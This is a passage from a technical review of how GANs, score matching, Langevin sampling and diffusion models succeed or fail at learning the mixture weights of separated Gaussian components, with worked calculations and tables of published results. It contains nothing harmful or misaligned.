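| Plain GAN | 17.3 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| ALI | 24.1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 23.8 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| PacGAN, two samples | 23.8 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| PacGAN, three samples | 24.6 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| PacGAN, four samples | 24.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

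Only about half of the plain GAN's error comes from the eight or so components it misses, and the rest comes from uneven weights among the 17 it covers. This split is approximate because it uses averages over ten runs and because the count and the reverse KL use slightly different rules to assign samples. On the ring, the plain GAN's reverse KL is 0.45, of which missing components explain about 0.24.

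For the better methods, most of the remaining error is reweighting. An unevenness of 0.03 results if about half of the 25 components have a weight of about 0.03 and the rest about 0.05, when all should have 0.04. Sampling error with 2,500 samples accounts for only about 0.005 of this 0.03. So a model can cover 24.8 of 25 components and still have weights that are typically off by a fifth or a quarter.

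Minibatch discrimination on the ring is the extreme case. Two of its ten runs covered no components, and the other eight covered about 5.4 on average. The reverse KL over those eight runs is 1.93, close to the ln 8, or 2.08, that a model would score with all its samples on one component. Nearly all the samples were closest to a single mean, and the other components counted as covered because a few samples landed near them.

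### Packing

PacGAN changes only the discriminator's input. Instead of one sample at a time, the discriminator receives m samples together, either all real or all generated, and classifies the group as a whole. Lin and colleagues argue that a lack of variety is easier to detect in a group than in a single sample.

Suppose a mixture has ten components with a weight of 0.1 each. One model drops two components and gives the other eight a weight of 0.125 each. Another covers all ten but gives five of them 0.06 each and the other five 0.14 each. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data, since a fifth of their samples would have to move to other components to match it. The theory in the PacGAN paper assumes an ideal discriminator that outputs only "real" or "generated", which makes the generator's penalty depend only on total variation. The two models therefore get the same penalty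 when the discriminator is given one sample at a time.

With pairs of samples, they no longer do. There are 100 ordered pairs of components, and the data produce each with probability 0.01. The model that drops two components never produces the 36 pairs that contain one of them, so its total variation on pairs is 0.36. The uneven model produces all 100 pairs. A pair of two underweighted components has probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, which is 0.0064 too low, and there are 25 such pairs. A mixed pair has probability 0.06 × 0.14 = 0.0084, which is 0.0016 too low, and there are 50 of those. The shortfalls add up to 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. The gap widens with larger groups:

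| Samples per group | Two components dropped | All covered, uneven weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Lin and colleagues use a continuous version of this example, with a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. They prove that if two distributions have total variation τ on single samples, their total variation on groups of m is at most 1 − (1 − τ)^m. Dropping components entirely reaches this limit, so for a given τ, packing penalises no error more heavily than mode dropping.

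However, real GANs train with the logistic loss, whose ideal penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and this divergence differs between the two models even on single samples. It is 0.075 for the model that drops two components and 0.021 for the uneven one. On pairs, the values are 0.145 and 0.041, so packing roughly doubles both penalties and leaves their ratio almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues show two other models with the same Jensen–Shannon divergence on single samples and different values on groups, but they leave an exact result for this divergence as an open question. The total variation argument therefore probably explains only part of why packing works so well in their experiments.

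The extra parameters that packing adds to the discriminator's input layer don't explain its advantage. Lin and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layers from 50 to 250 units on the grid, and the number of parameters had little effect for any method. The packed versions still did better than the plain GAN. Packing didn't improve the individual samples, though. With four samples per group, 93.6 per cent of the grid samples were high-quality, compared with 94.8 per cent for the plain GAN and 98.9 per cent for the real data.

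### How the loss weights the samples

Eide and colleagues trace mode dropping to a common change in the generator's loss. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises generated samples, so its output D is close to 0 for them. The gradient of log(1 − D) with respect to the generator's parameters then almost vanishes, and the generator stops learning. To fix this, Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed in 2014 that the generator maximise log D instead. This non-saturating loss has the same ideal solution as the minimax loss.

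For a single generated sample, the two losses give gradients in the same direction but of different sizes. The size is proportional to D under the minimax loss and to 1 − D under the non-saturating loss. Suppose that two components should have equal weights but the generator gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.36 at the overweighted component and 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 at the underweighted one. Each component's influence on the update is its share of the samples times the size factor:

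| Loss | Overweighted component | Underweighted component | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32 | 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.083 | 3.9 |
| Non-saturating | 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58 | 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.017 | 35 |

The overweighted component has nine times as many samples as the other. It contributes about four times as much to the generator's gradient under the minimax loss, and 35 times as much under the non-saturating loss. Both components depend on the same network parameters, so updates that mostly reflect the larger component can gradually erase the network's ability to produce the smaller one. A component with no generated samples contributes nothing under either loss, because the generator receives the discriminator's gradient only at the points it generates.

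Eide and colleagues chose the settings of their ring experiment to reproduce the hopping between components that earlier papers had shown. The GAN with the non-saturating loss hopped, while the one with the minimax loss covered all eight components reasonably well. Their second mixture is more informative because they report the share of every component. It has 12 components along an outward spiral, with weights that rise from 2 to 15 per cent. The table gives the percentage of samples within three standard deviations of each mean.

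| Component | Data | Minimax loss | Non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 12 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 11 | 11 | 25 |
| 10 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| 11 | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| 12 | 15 | 15 | 1.2 |
| None | – | 2.5 | 4.3 |

With the minimax loss, no component is off by more than 1.4 percentage points, and the shortfalls add up to about 5 points. With the non-saturating loss, they add up to about 51 points, of which 19 come from the two empty components and 32 from components that are present but get too few samples. The errors don't follow the true weights. Component 12 has the largest true weight but gets 1.2 per cent of the samples, while component 3 has a true weight of 4.3 per cent and gets 12 per cent.

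The table makes the comparison look more conclusive than it is. Eide and colleagues say that results on such mixtures vary a lot between runs, and that in some settings both losses cover every component or both drop some. The difference also shrinks when the discriminator is strongly regularised, because its outputs then stay closer to ½, where D and 1 − D are equal and the two losses weight samples alike. But for an unregularised GAN the explanation fits the pattern well, and Eide and colleagues' tests on images, with ten runs per loss, are consistent with it.

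### Rings with unequal weights

The standard ring and grid have equal weights, so they can't show whether a GAN learns unequal proportions or merely spreads its samples evenly. *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tests a ring in which one component has a weight of 0.86 and the other seven have 0.02 each. Its plain GAN collapsed on this ring. With an added penalty for differences between the generated samples and the data in each coordinate's mean and standard deviation, the generator produced samples from the light components too. The paper shows this only in plots, so it is unclear whether each light component received a share of the samples near 0.02 or, say, 0.05.

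Gong and colleagues attribute mode collapse to training batches that miss some components, which let the generator minimize the loss for that batch without covering the whole mixture. This is plausible for small batches. With 100 samples per batch, as in the PacGAN experiments, about a third of batches from the grid lack at least one component. But Gong and colleagues used batches of 512 for the ring. Even a component of weight 0.02 is then absent from only about one batch in 30,000, so missing components can hardly explain the collapse they observed.

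The penalty can also be zero when the weights are wrong. If a generator covers every other component of the equal-weight ring, with a quarter of its samples on each, its samples have the same mean and standard deviation in each coordinate as the full ring, so the penalty is zero although half of the components are missing. On the unequal ring, the penalty is zero if the generator gives the heavy component a weight of 0.84, drops three of the light ones and gives the other four 0.04 each. If a GAN with this penalty learns the right weights, the discriminator must be part of the reason.

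In *IID-GAN*, Shi, Li and Yan (2021) distinguish "hard" mode dropping from "soft" mode deficiency, in which reweighting leaves a component with too little probability. They require the generator to send exactly the right share of its random input to each region of the data. Running a perfect generator backwards on real data would then produce a standard Gaussian. So they train an inverse network, like VEEGAN's reconstructor, and penalise each batch of inverted data points if its mean and standard deviation differ from 0 and 1. They argue that reconstructing individual points alone cannot correct the proportions, because an imbalance is a property of the whole distribution. On the ring, they show that VEEGAN's reconstructor does not map the real data to a proper Gaussian, although it is trained to do so.

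### The grid in 2026

Simple GANs still have trouble with the grid nearly ten years after unrolling was introduced. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, focus on a different failure, in which the generator reaches a component but maps many random inputs to nearly the same point inside it, so the generated component is far too narrow.

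Their remedy adds a network that has to work out which random input in the batch produced each generated sample. For a batch of B samples, the pairing loss is

−(1/B) Σ_i log [exp(ℓ_ii) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_ij)]

where ℓ_ij is the network's score for the match between sample i and input j. If two inputs give almost the same sample, the network can't tell which one produced it, and the loss goes up. The generator trains to lower this loss along with its usual one, which pushes it to give different inputs distinguishable outputs.

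The results on the grid of 25 Gaussians include three measures: precision, recall and coverage. Precision is the share of generated samples that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real samples that lie close to generated ones. Coverage here is the share of real samples that have at least one generated sample within their own neighbourhood, not the number of components the model reaches. A perfect model should have a coverage close to 1.

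| Method | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 0.728 | 0.947 | 0.218 |
| With a gradient penalty | 0.634 | 0.911 | 0.314 |
| With a gradient penalty and pairing | 0.759 | 0.940 | 0.432 |
| Mode-seeking GAN with a gradient penalty | 0.354 | 0.940 | 0.255 |

The R1 gradient penalty keeps the discriminator from changing too steeply around real data points. The mode-seeking GAN rewards the generator for producing samples that are far apart, which appears to scatter many of them away from the components. Pairing gives the best coverage, but its score of 0.432 is still far from what a correct model would reach.

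Recall is above 0.9 for every method, but this does not show that all 25 components are present. A real sample counts towards recall if it lies within the neighbourhood of some generated sample, and that neighbourhood is larger when the nearest other generated samples are farther away. Isolated samples between the components therefore have large neighbourhoods, which can include a component that has no samples of its own. The plain GAN has a precision of 0.728, so about 27% of its samples lie outside the neighbourhoods of the real samples and could have this effect.

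Low coverage could come from components that are too narrow, from components with too few samples, or from both. Lin, Huang and Liu describe the plain GAN as sending large parts of its input to a subset of neighbouring components, which would be reweighting, but they report no component weights. The pairing loss has no term involving the data, so a generator could give one component twice its proper share and still have a low pairing loss, as long as its samples there were spread out enough to tell apart.

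## Score matching on two separated Gaussians

Unlike the pairing loss, score matching (the training method that diffusion models grew out of) depends on the true weights, but only through the score in the gaps between components. If the gaps contain almost no data, a network can learn the score accurately wherever there are data and still represent a mixture with badly wrong weights.

### How the weights drop out of the score

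Close to component k of a well-separated mixture, the other components add almost nothing to the density, so

log p(x) ≈ log π_k + log N(x; μ_k, Σ_k)

The score is the gradient of this with respect to x. Since log π_k does not depend on x, its gradient is zero and the weight disappears. The exact score of any mixture of Gaussians is

∇ log p(x) = Σ_k r_k(x) ∇ log N(x; μ_k, Σ_k)

where r_k(x) is the responsibility of component k. The weights affect the score only by changing the responsibilities, and these are almost exactly 0 or 1 wherever one component dominates.

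For two unit-variance Gaussians at −μ and μ, with weight γ on the right-hand one, the density is proportional to

e^(−x²/2) [γ e^(μx) + (1 − γ) e^(−μx)]

The bracket is a constant times cosh(μx + ½ log(γ/(1 − γ))), and differentiating the logarithm gives

s(x) = −x + μ tanh(μx + ½ log(γ/(1 − γ)))

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 around zero, so the score is −x − μ to the left of the gap, as it would be for the left-hand Gaussian alone, and −x + μ to the right. Changing γ only moves the point where the score switches between these two forms, x = −log(γ/(1 − γ))/(2μ).

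In the running example, μ is 5 and γ is 0.8, so the switch is at −0.14 instead of at 0, where it would be with equal weights. The density at 0 is about 0.0000015, and only one data point in 300,000 falls between −0.5 and 0.5. The scores of this mixture and the equal-weight mixture differ by as much as 3.3 inside the gap, but by about 0.001 at x = −1 and by less than 10⁻²⁰ at either centre.

An exact score would still determine the weights. Integrating the score from −5 to 5 gives the difference in log density between the two centres, which is log(γ/(1 − γ)). This is log 4, or 1.39, in the running example and 0 for equal weights. The score jumps by 10 at the switching point, so moving that point 0.139 to the left adds 10 × 0.139 = 1.39 to the integral. But a learned score has errors, and an average error of 0.14 over the ten units between the centres is enough to confuse a 0.5/0.5 split with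 a 0.8/0.2 split.

The same problem occurs with whole-number data. In *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood*, Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues (2022) replace the gradient with the ratio p(x − 1)/p(x), in which the weight of a dominant component cancels, and they encounter the problem with two Poisson components. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2026) has a related result for data on a surface with a little added noise of standard deviation σ. The score contains more information about where the surface is than about how the data spread over it, by a factor of order 1/σ².

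### The Fisher divergence

Score matching fits a model q to data from p by minimising the Fisher divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the two scores:

FD(p‖q) = ½ ∫ p(x) ‖∇ log p(x) − ∇ log q(x)‖² dx

Nobody knows ∇ log p for real data, but Hyvärinen showed in 2005 that it is not needed. Expanding the square leaves a cross term, and integration by parts turns that term into a derivative of the model's score. In one dimension, with s_q for the model's score,

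FD(p‖q) = E_p[½ s_q(x)² + s_q′(x)] + constant

The constant does not depend on the model, so training needs only the model's score and its derivative at the data points. For large networks the derivative takes a lot of computation, and *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) gives this as the reason large models learn the score of noisy data instead.

Score matching is popular because it works for models known only up to a constant. An energy-based model, for example, has the density e^(−f(x))/Z, where a network computes f and Z is intractable. Taking the gradient of the log density removes Z. It also removes the component weights, since each weight is a constant factor on its own part of the space.

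The table compares the forward KL with the Fisher divergence for models of the running example that have the correct components but the wrong weights.

| Model's weights at 5 and −5 | Forward KL | Fisher divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.000002 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.00001 |
| 0.999999 and 0.000001 | 2.3 | 0.001 |
| 1 and 0 | 9.5 | 10 |

Score matching does penalise a missing component heavily. In the last row, the model's score near −5 points towards the wrong centre and is off by 10 for a fifth of the data. But giving the missing component a weight of just one in a million reduces the Fisher divergence from 10 to about 0.001, because the score near −5 is then right.

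Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, proved that the Fisher divergence between two such mixtures tends to zero as the components move apart, whatever the weights. They also compared data from a single Gaussian with a model that mixes this Gaussian with a distant one. When the model had 99.9 per cent of its probability on the distant Gaussian, the Fisher divergence was 0.0000016. The forward KL of that model is log 1000, or 6.9. They extended the proof to Stein discrepancies, which use scores to measure how well samples fit a target density, so a sampler with the wrong proportions can pass such a check.

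The reverse Fisher divergence, which averages over the model's samples instead of the data, is sensitive to the far-away extra component because the model's samples land there and the two scores disagree. *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Score Matching in Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) fits a model with two components to a single Gaussian. Gradient descent on the ordinary Fisher divergence ends at a wrong distribution, while descent on the reverse divergence recovers the target almost perfectly. The reverse divergence is no more sensitive to wrong weights, though. It is about 0.000003 for the first row of the table, because the model has as few samples in the gap as the data do.

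*Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Barber and colleagues, 2022) proved that if the region where the density is positive is connected, the Fisher divergence is zero only for identical distributions. If that region consists of separate pieces, the divergence can be zero even when the model's weights are wrong. Gaussians have positive density everywhere, so score matching on the running example is correct in principle and fails only because too few data fall in the gap.

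### How much data the weights need

Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Exponential Family Densities*, had pointed out the problem a year before the paper devoted to it. They train models whose log density is a sum of smooth bumps, called kernels, and they note that score matching on two disconnected components is "equally happy with any reweighting of the components". The ratio of the densities at the two components then depends on settings that have nothing to do with the data. In a simplified case with very wide kernels, it is approximately

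exp[(D/(2σ²λ)) (π − ½)]

where D is the dimension, σ the kernel width, λ the strength of a penalty on large coefficients and π the true weight of one component. For a true weight of 0.8 the ratio should be 4. The formula gives 1.35 if D/(2σ²λ) is 1 and about 400 if it is 20.

Wenliang and colleagues work around this problem by clustering the data, fitting a separate model to each cluster, and weighting each model by the number of points in its cluster. This is easy when the clusters are obvious, but they expect it to be difficult in high dimensions, where samples are sparse and components may be only partly separated.

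With enough data, score matching would find the mixture weights without clustering, but the amount it needs depends on the distribution. Luo and Hashemi (2026), in *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression*, cite a 2023 result by Koehler and colleagues that ties the statistical efficiency of score matching to isoperimetry. A distribution has poor isoperimetry if one can cut it into two large parts through a region of very low probability, as with a mixture of distant Gaussians. Score matching then needs far more data than maximum likelihood to reach the same accuracy.

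When the data come from two equally weighted unit-variance Gaussians at −5 and 5, and the model already has both components right, score matching needs far more data than maximum likelihood to estimate γ. For a standard error of 0.05, maximum likelihood needs about 100 points, since it essentially counts how many fall on each side of 0. Score matching needs about 60 million, by the usual large-sample formula, and almost all its information about γ comes from the roughly 200 of them between −0.5 and 0.5.

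Luo and Hashemi prove a related result for mixtures of two regression lines with opposite slopes, where training adds noise to the data. At any fixed noise level, the gradient of the score matching loss with respect to the weights tends to zero as the components separate. When the components are far apart, gradient descent would therefore barely change the weights, even with unlimited data.

### Langevin sampling from the score

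Langevin sampling turns a score into samples by repeating one small update:

x ← x + ε s(x) + √(2ε) z

where ε is the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. If the score is exact and the steps are small, the distribution of x eventually approaches p, including the correct weights.

For separated components this takes a very long time. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by ε. Within a component of the running example, a point's position almost stops depending on where it started after about one unit of time. To reach the other component, the point has to move, by chance, several standard deviations against the pull of the score. Moving from the smaller component to the larger takes about 110,000 units on average, or 11 million steps with ε = 0.01. Moving back takes about four times as long, and this difference eventually produces the weights 0.8 and 0.2.

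In a run of ordinary length, hardly any points cross the gap after the first few steps, so the proportions depend on where the points start. If they start from a standard Gaussian centred at 0, about 55 per cent settle in the component that should have 80 per cent. If they start near −10, almost none do. The true weights affect the proportions only by moving the switching point from 0 to −0.14.

Song and Ermon showed this in 2019 on the two-dimensional version of the running example. They gave the sampler the exact score, so there was no learning error, but the samples still had visibly wrong proportions. Starting points spread evenly over a square around the origin would put about 51 per cent of the samples in the larger component.

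Wenliang and Kanagawa compared Langevin sampling with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which moves a set of points together. Each point follows a weighted average of the scores at nearby points, plus a term that pushes points apart. They proved that if the points already form the right components in the wrong proportions, the SVGD update is close to zero. In their tests, the final points depended heavily on the starting points, and spreading the starting points widely did not solve this. They also ran both methods, and two combinations of them, on mixtures in which the left-hand component had a weight between 0.1 and 0.4, with 20 runs for each weight. The combinations estimated the weights better than either method alone, but none of the four found the correct weights reliably.

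A common way to help samples cross gaps is to flatten the density by raising it to a power b below 1, then increase b to 1 during sampling. This also changes the weights. For two components of the same shape, the weight of the larger one changes from γ to γ^b/(γ^b + (1 − γ)^b), which is about 0.57 for γ = 0.8 and b = 0.2. As b increases, the correct weight rises towards 0.8, but once the gap is too empty for samples to cross, their proportions stop changing. Wenliang and Kanagawa show this on a mixture whose components become isolated at about b = 0.5, and note that it happens with any schedule for b. Adding Gaussian noise to the data also fills the gap but leaves the weights unchanged, which is why diffusion models can recover them.

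### Filling the gap during training

Zhang and colleagues make the weights visible by mixing a broad distribution m into both the data and the model before comparing scores:

p̃(x) = β p(x) + (1 − β) m(x), q̃(x) = β q(x) + (1 − β) m(x)

Their mixture Fisher divergence is the ordinary Fisher divergence between p̃ and q̃. They prove that it is zero only when p = q, even if the components of p are disconnected.

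It works because each component now borders m instead of an empty gap. On the flank of a component, the score changes from that of m to that of the component at a point that depends on the component's weight. With β = 0.5 and m a Gaussian at 0 with a standard deviation of 3, this point on the left flank of the component at 5 is about 3.28 if the component has weight 0.8, and about 3.52 if it has weight 0.5. The shift of 0.24 is not much larger than the 0.14 in the original mixture, but the density of p̃ there is about 0.07, nearly 50,000 times the density in the original gap.

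The score of q̃ depends on the normalising constant of q, which score matching is meant to avoid computing. Zhang and colleagues therefore train an energy-based model directly on the mixed data. After training, they estimate the model's normalising constant once, then subtract (1 − β)m from the normalised density and divide by β to get the density of the original data.

Zhang and colleagues test the method on four unit-variance Gaussians in the plane, at the corners of a square of side 10, with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The forward KL falls from 3.52 with ordinary score matching to 0.17 with their method. If wrong weights caused all of the error under ordinary score matching, at least one component had less than a thirtieth of its proper weight. The improvement is large but doesn't establish that the new weights are right, since a model with perfect components and equal weights would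 have a KL of only 0.11. The remaining error might come from the components' shapes. They show the densities as plots and don't report the four weights.

There is no theory for choosing β. Zhang and colleagues use 0.8, after reasoning that one extreme makes the model learn mostly m while the other brings the blindness back. They compute the normalising constant by numerical integration over the plane, which is impossible for images. The subtraction can also give a negative density if the estimate of p̃ is slightly too low in the gap.

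A simpler idea is to add noise to the data at the start of training and gradually reduce it to zero. Zhang and colleagues tried this on two Gaussians with weights 0.2 and 0.8. The energy-based model learned the right weights while the noise was large but lost them when the noise was nearly gone, because the loss no longer constrained them.

OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, keep several noise levels and add a classification task, in which the model uses its estimated densities at all levels to identify which level produced a noisy sample. This task depends on density values instead of slopes, so the factor π_k no longer drops out. If the model gives a component twice its correct weight at a low noise level, it will attribute too many points near that component to that level. The classification loss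 alone has many solutions, because multiplying the densities at all levels by the same function of x leaves every classification unchanged. OuYang and colleagues prove that adding the usual score matching loss makes the solution unique. The method also avoids computing a normalising constant, so it suits high-dimensional data better than the mixture Fisher divergence.

### One-step generators trained on score differences

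Score blindness also affects generators that never run Langevin sampling. MGFlow, the method proposed in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, compares its Gaussian mixtures in the feature space of a fixed, pretrained network. The mixture for the real features, P, has weights π_k and stays fixed. The mixture for the generated features, Q, has weights ω_k and changes during training. A natural update moves each generated feature z along

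v(z) = ∇ log P(z) − ∇ log Q(z)

which is the direction that reduces the reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), fastest. Suppose that Q has the right components and the wrong weights. Near component k, the ratio Q/P is then almost constant and equal to ω_k/π_k. The KL depends on the logarithm of this ratio and can be large, but v is minus its gradient and is almost zero. Training stalls although the loss is far from its minimum.

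The toy experiment in the paper uses an equal-weight mixture of two Gaussians centred at −3.5 and 3.5 on the horizontal axis of the plane. Each has a standard deviation of 0.7, so the centres are ten standard deviations apart, as in the running example. The experiment starts 2,048 points in a small cloud centred at −0.5 and moves them along v. After 200 steps, 85.1 per cent of the points are in the left-hand component and 14.9 per cent in the right. The reverse KL between these weights and the equal ones is 0.27, and v barely reduces it. About 87 per cent of the points started to the left of 0, so the final proportions mostly reflect the starting positions, as in Langevin sampling.

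The remedy in MGFlow has two parts, and the toy experiment needs both. The first is fixed-mass assignment. For a batch of B generated features, the method solves a small optimisation problem that assigns Bπ_k of them to component k in the way that makes the features most probable overall. In the toy experiment, this assigns the rightmost half of the cloud to the right-hand component. The cut is therefore at about −0.5 instead of 0, and more than a third of the points start on the left but have to move to the right.

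Assignment alone does not move them, because v still depends only on where a point is. With fixed-mass assignment and the old update, the points collapse onto one component. So MGFlow also changes the update. It compares each component of Q only with its partner in P, and a feature assigned to component k follows

∇ log p_k(z) − ∇ log q_k(z)

where p_k and q_k are the two Gaussians without their weights. A point on the left that belongs to the right-hand group now feels a pull towards the right-hand centre, however empty the gap is. With both changes, the points end up in the correct proportions.

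An experiment on ImageNet photographs compares the same variants, with four components. It measures the distance between generated and real images in six feature spaces, on a scale where held-out real images get a value of 1. The second column uses optimal transport instead of scores. Optimal transport measures how far the features would have to move to match the real distribution, so it detects wrong weights even when the gap between components is empty.

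| Assignment and update | Score-based | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| By responsibility, whole mixture | 173.6 | 26.8 |
| Fixed mass, whole mixture | 146.9 | 23.7 |
| Fixed mass, paired components | 23.3 | 23.4 |

Pairing makes a very large difference to the score-based method and hardly any to optimal transport, which fits the explanation from score blindness. The test is not clean, however, because the generator was originally a multi-step model. Its one-step output started very far from the real images, and the paper suggests that this disrupted the assignments. The experiment also does not measure how many images each component received.

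MGFlow takes the proportions from the mixture fitted to the real features rather than learning them from the scores, much as the clustering workaround of Wenliang and colleagues takes them from counts. It can therefore correct only the proportions between the components of that mixture. If a component contains two separate groups of images, their relative shares can still be wrong.

### Drifting models

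Drifting models are another recent kind of one-step generator. During training, each generated point moves towards nearby data points and away from nearby generated ones, and the network then learns to produce the moved points. The strength of each pull depends on distance through a kernel. For a Gaussian kernel of width h, the movement equals

h² [∇ log p_h(x) − ∇ log q_h(x)]

where p_h and q_h are the data and model distributions after adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation h. This is the score difference again, for slightly blurred distributions, so a narrow kernel should have the same blindness.

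Suppose a drifting model of the running example has the right components but weights them equally, so that three tenths of its samples need to move from −5 to 5. With a kernel of width 1, the drift at −5 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a width of 3, the blurred components overlap and the drift is about 0.18, which is large enough to move samples across.

A wide kernel has the opposite weakness, because it blurs fine detail. Assuming unlimited data and a perfect network, Stéphanovitch and Aamari (2026) prove in *Convergence rates for generative drifting flows* that, with a single Gaussian kernel of fixed width, the KL divergence for the hardest targets in a class of smooth distributions shrinks no faster than (log t)^(−β), where t is training time and β measures how smooth the targets are. For β = 1, halving the KL divergence at this rate requires squaring the training time. For a Laplace kernel,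 which falls off more slowly with distance, the limit is less severe: a power of t.

Their proof concerns fine structure, not component weights. Combined with the calculation above, though, it suggests that a single kernel width will often be a poor compromise, since distant components need a wide kernel and sharp detail needs a narrow one. Stéphanovitch and Aamari propose averaging the drift over a continuous range of widths, and prove that the error then falls exponentially with time. The guarantee covers only targets already close to a simple reference distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, so it does not apply to a mixture with an empty gap.

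## Diffusion models and the recovery of the weights

A diffusion model learns the score at every noise level from clean data to pure noise, so it does not have to use a single kernel width. Where the noise makes the components overlap, the score depends strongly on their weights. At lower noise levels, the score determines the position and shape of each component. With accurate scores and enough sampling steps, the samples should contain the components in the right proportions.

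### How noise restores the weights

The usual forward process turns a data point x₀ into

x = √α x₀ + √(1 − α) z

where z is standard Gaussian noise and α is the amount of signal left, which falls from 1 to almost 0. For two unit-variance Gaussians at −μ and μ, the process pulls the centres in to −m and m, with m = √α μ, and leaves the variance at α + (1 − α) = 1. It treats points from both components alike, so the weights stay the same. The noisy score therefore has the same form as the clean one, with m in place of μ:

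s(x) = −x + m tanh(mx + ½ log(γ/(1 − γ)))

In the running example, the centres are at −1 and 1 when α = 0.04, so the components overlap heavily. The scores for weights of 0.8 and 0.5 then differ by up to 0.67, and by more than 0.1 at about two thirds of the noisy points. In clean data, they differ by more than 0.1 at only about one point in 350,000. The table gives the Fisher divergence between the two mixtures as the noise increases.

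| Signal left, α | Centres | Fisher divergence between weights 0.8 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5 | 0.000002 |
| 0.64 | ±4 | 0.0002 |
| 0.36 | ±3 | 0.004 |
| 0.16 | ±2 | 0.032 |
| 0.04 | ±1 | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | ±0.5 | 0.032 |
| 0.0004 | ±0.1 | 0.002 |

The divergence peaks near α = 0.04 and fades on both sides. At very high noise, the score depends on the data almost entirely through their mean. Luo and Hashemi prove this for mixtures of two regression lines, where score matching in the high-noise limit cannot separate the slope from the weights. The running example has a mean of 3, but so does a mixture with weights 0.75 and 0.25 and centres at 6 and −6. The low-noise scores determine that the centres are at ±5, and with those centres only a weight of 0.8 on the centre at 5 gives a mean of 3.

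An identity that Luo and Hashemi build on connects the table to likelihood. If one measures time by τ, with α = e^(−2τ), then

KL(p‖q) = 2 ∫₀ᵀ FD(p_τ‖q_τ) dτ + KL(p_T‖q_T)

where p_τ and q_τ are the noisy versions of p and q. Noise gradually erases the difference between two distributions, and the Fisher divergence is half the speed at which the KL divergence falls. For weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the KL starts at 0.193 and hardly changes while the gap is still empty. It is 0.104 at α = 0.04 and tends to zero as the noise takes over. Added up over all noise levels, the Fisher divergences give exactly the quantity that maximum likelihood minimises, although the clean score contributes almost nothing to the total.

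### The sensitivity index

Dennehy and colleagues measure how tightly the diffusion loss constrains the weight. Their loss averages the squared score error over a time t that runs from 0 to 1:

ℓ(γ, γ*) = E_t[(1 − α_t) E‖s_t^γ(x) − s_t^γ*(x)‖²]

Here γ* is the true weight, γ is the learned one, and the noise schedule sets α_t. The diffusion score sensitivity index is the smallest possible ratio of this loss to the squared error in the weight:

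L(γ*) = inf_γ ℓ(γ, γ*) / (γ − γ*)²

Rearranging the definition gives a guarantee:

(γ − γ*)² ≤ ℓ(γ, γ*) / L(γ*)

A small loss implies an accurate weight when the index is large, but not for the clean score of well-separated components, where the index is close to zero.

For two Gaussians nine standard deviations apart, Dennehy and colleagues give the lowest index over all true weights as 0.37 in the text and 0.27 in a figure caption. The two numbers probably belong to different settings. Integrating the definition numerically at γ* = ½ gives 0.37 for a linear schedule, α_t = exp(−10t²), without the factor 1 − α_t, and 0.27 for a cosine schedule with that factor. A loss of 0.001 would then allow a weight error of 0.05 in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

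The index is lowest at equal weights, so the guarantee is tighter when one component is rare. But the guarantee limits the absolute error, and for a rare component the relative error matters more. Halving a weight of 0.5 raises the KL by 0.144, while halving a weight of 0.01 raises it by only 0.002. By the identity above, the total signal in the noisy scores is also about 75 times smaller in the second case.

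Dennehy and colleagues also prove a lower bound for two unit-variance Gaussians in any number of dimensions, under a linear schedule:

L ≥ [1 − Φ(D√α₁)] [√(k² + 16) − k] e^(−(k² + k)/4) / [7β₁ γ*(1 − γ*)]

D is the distance between the centres, α₁ the signal left at the end of the noising process, β₁ the rate at which the noise grows (20 in the experiments) and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The number k is |log((1 − a)/a)| + |log((1 − γ*)/γ*)|, where the learned weight lies between a and 1 − a. The dimension does not appear because only a point's position along the line between the centres affects the result.

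With equal weights, a = 0.1 and D = 9, the bound is about 0.006, or roughly 1/65 of the index. At a loss of 0.001, this bound would allow a weight error of up to 0.42, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful in practice. The theorem proves that the index is positive, but one has to compute its size numerically.

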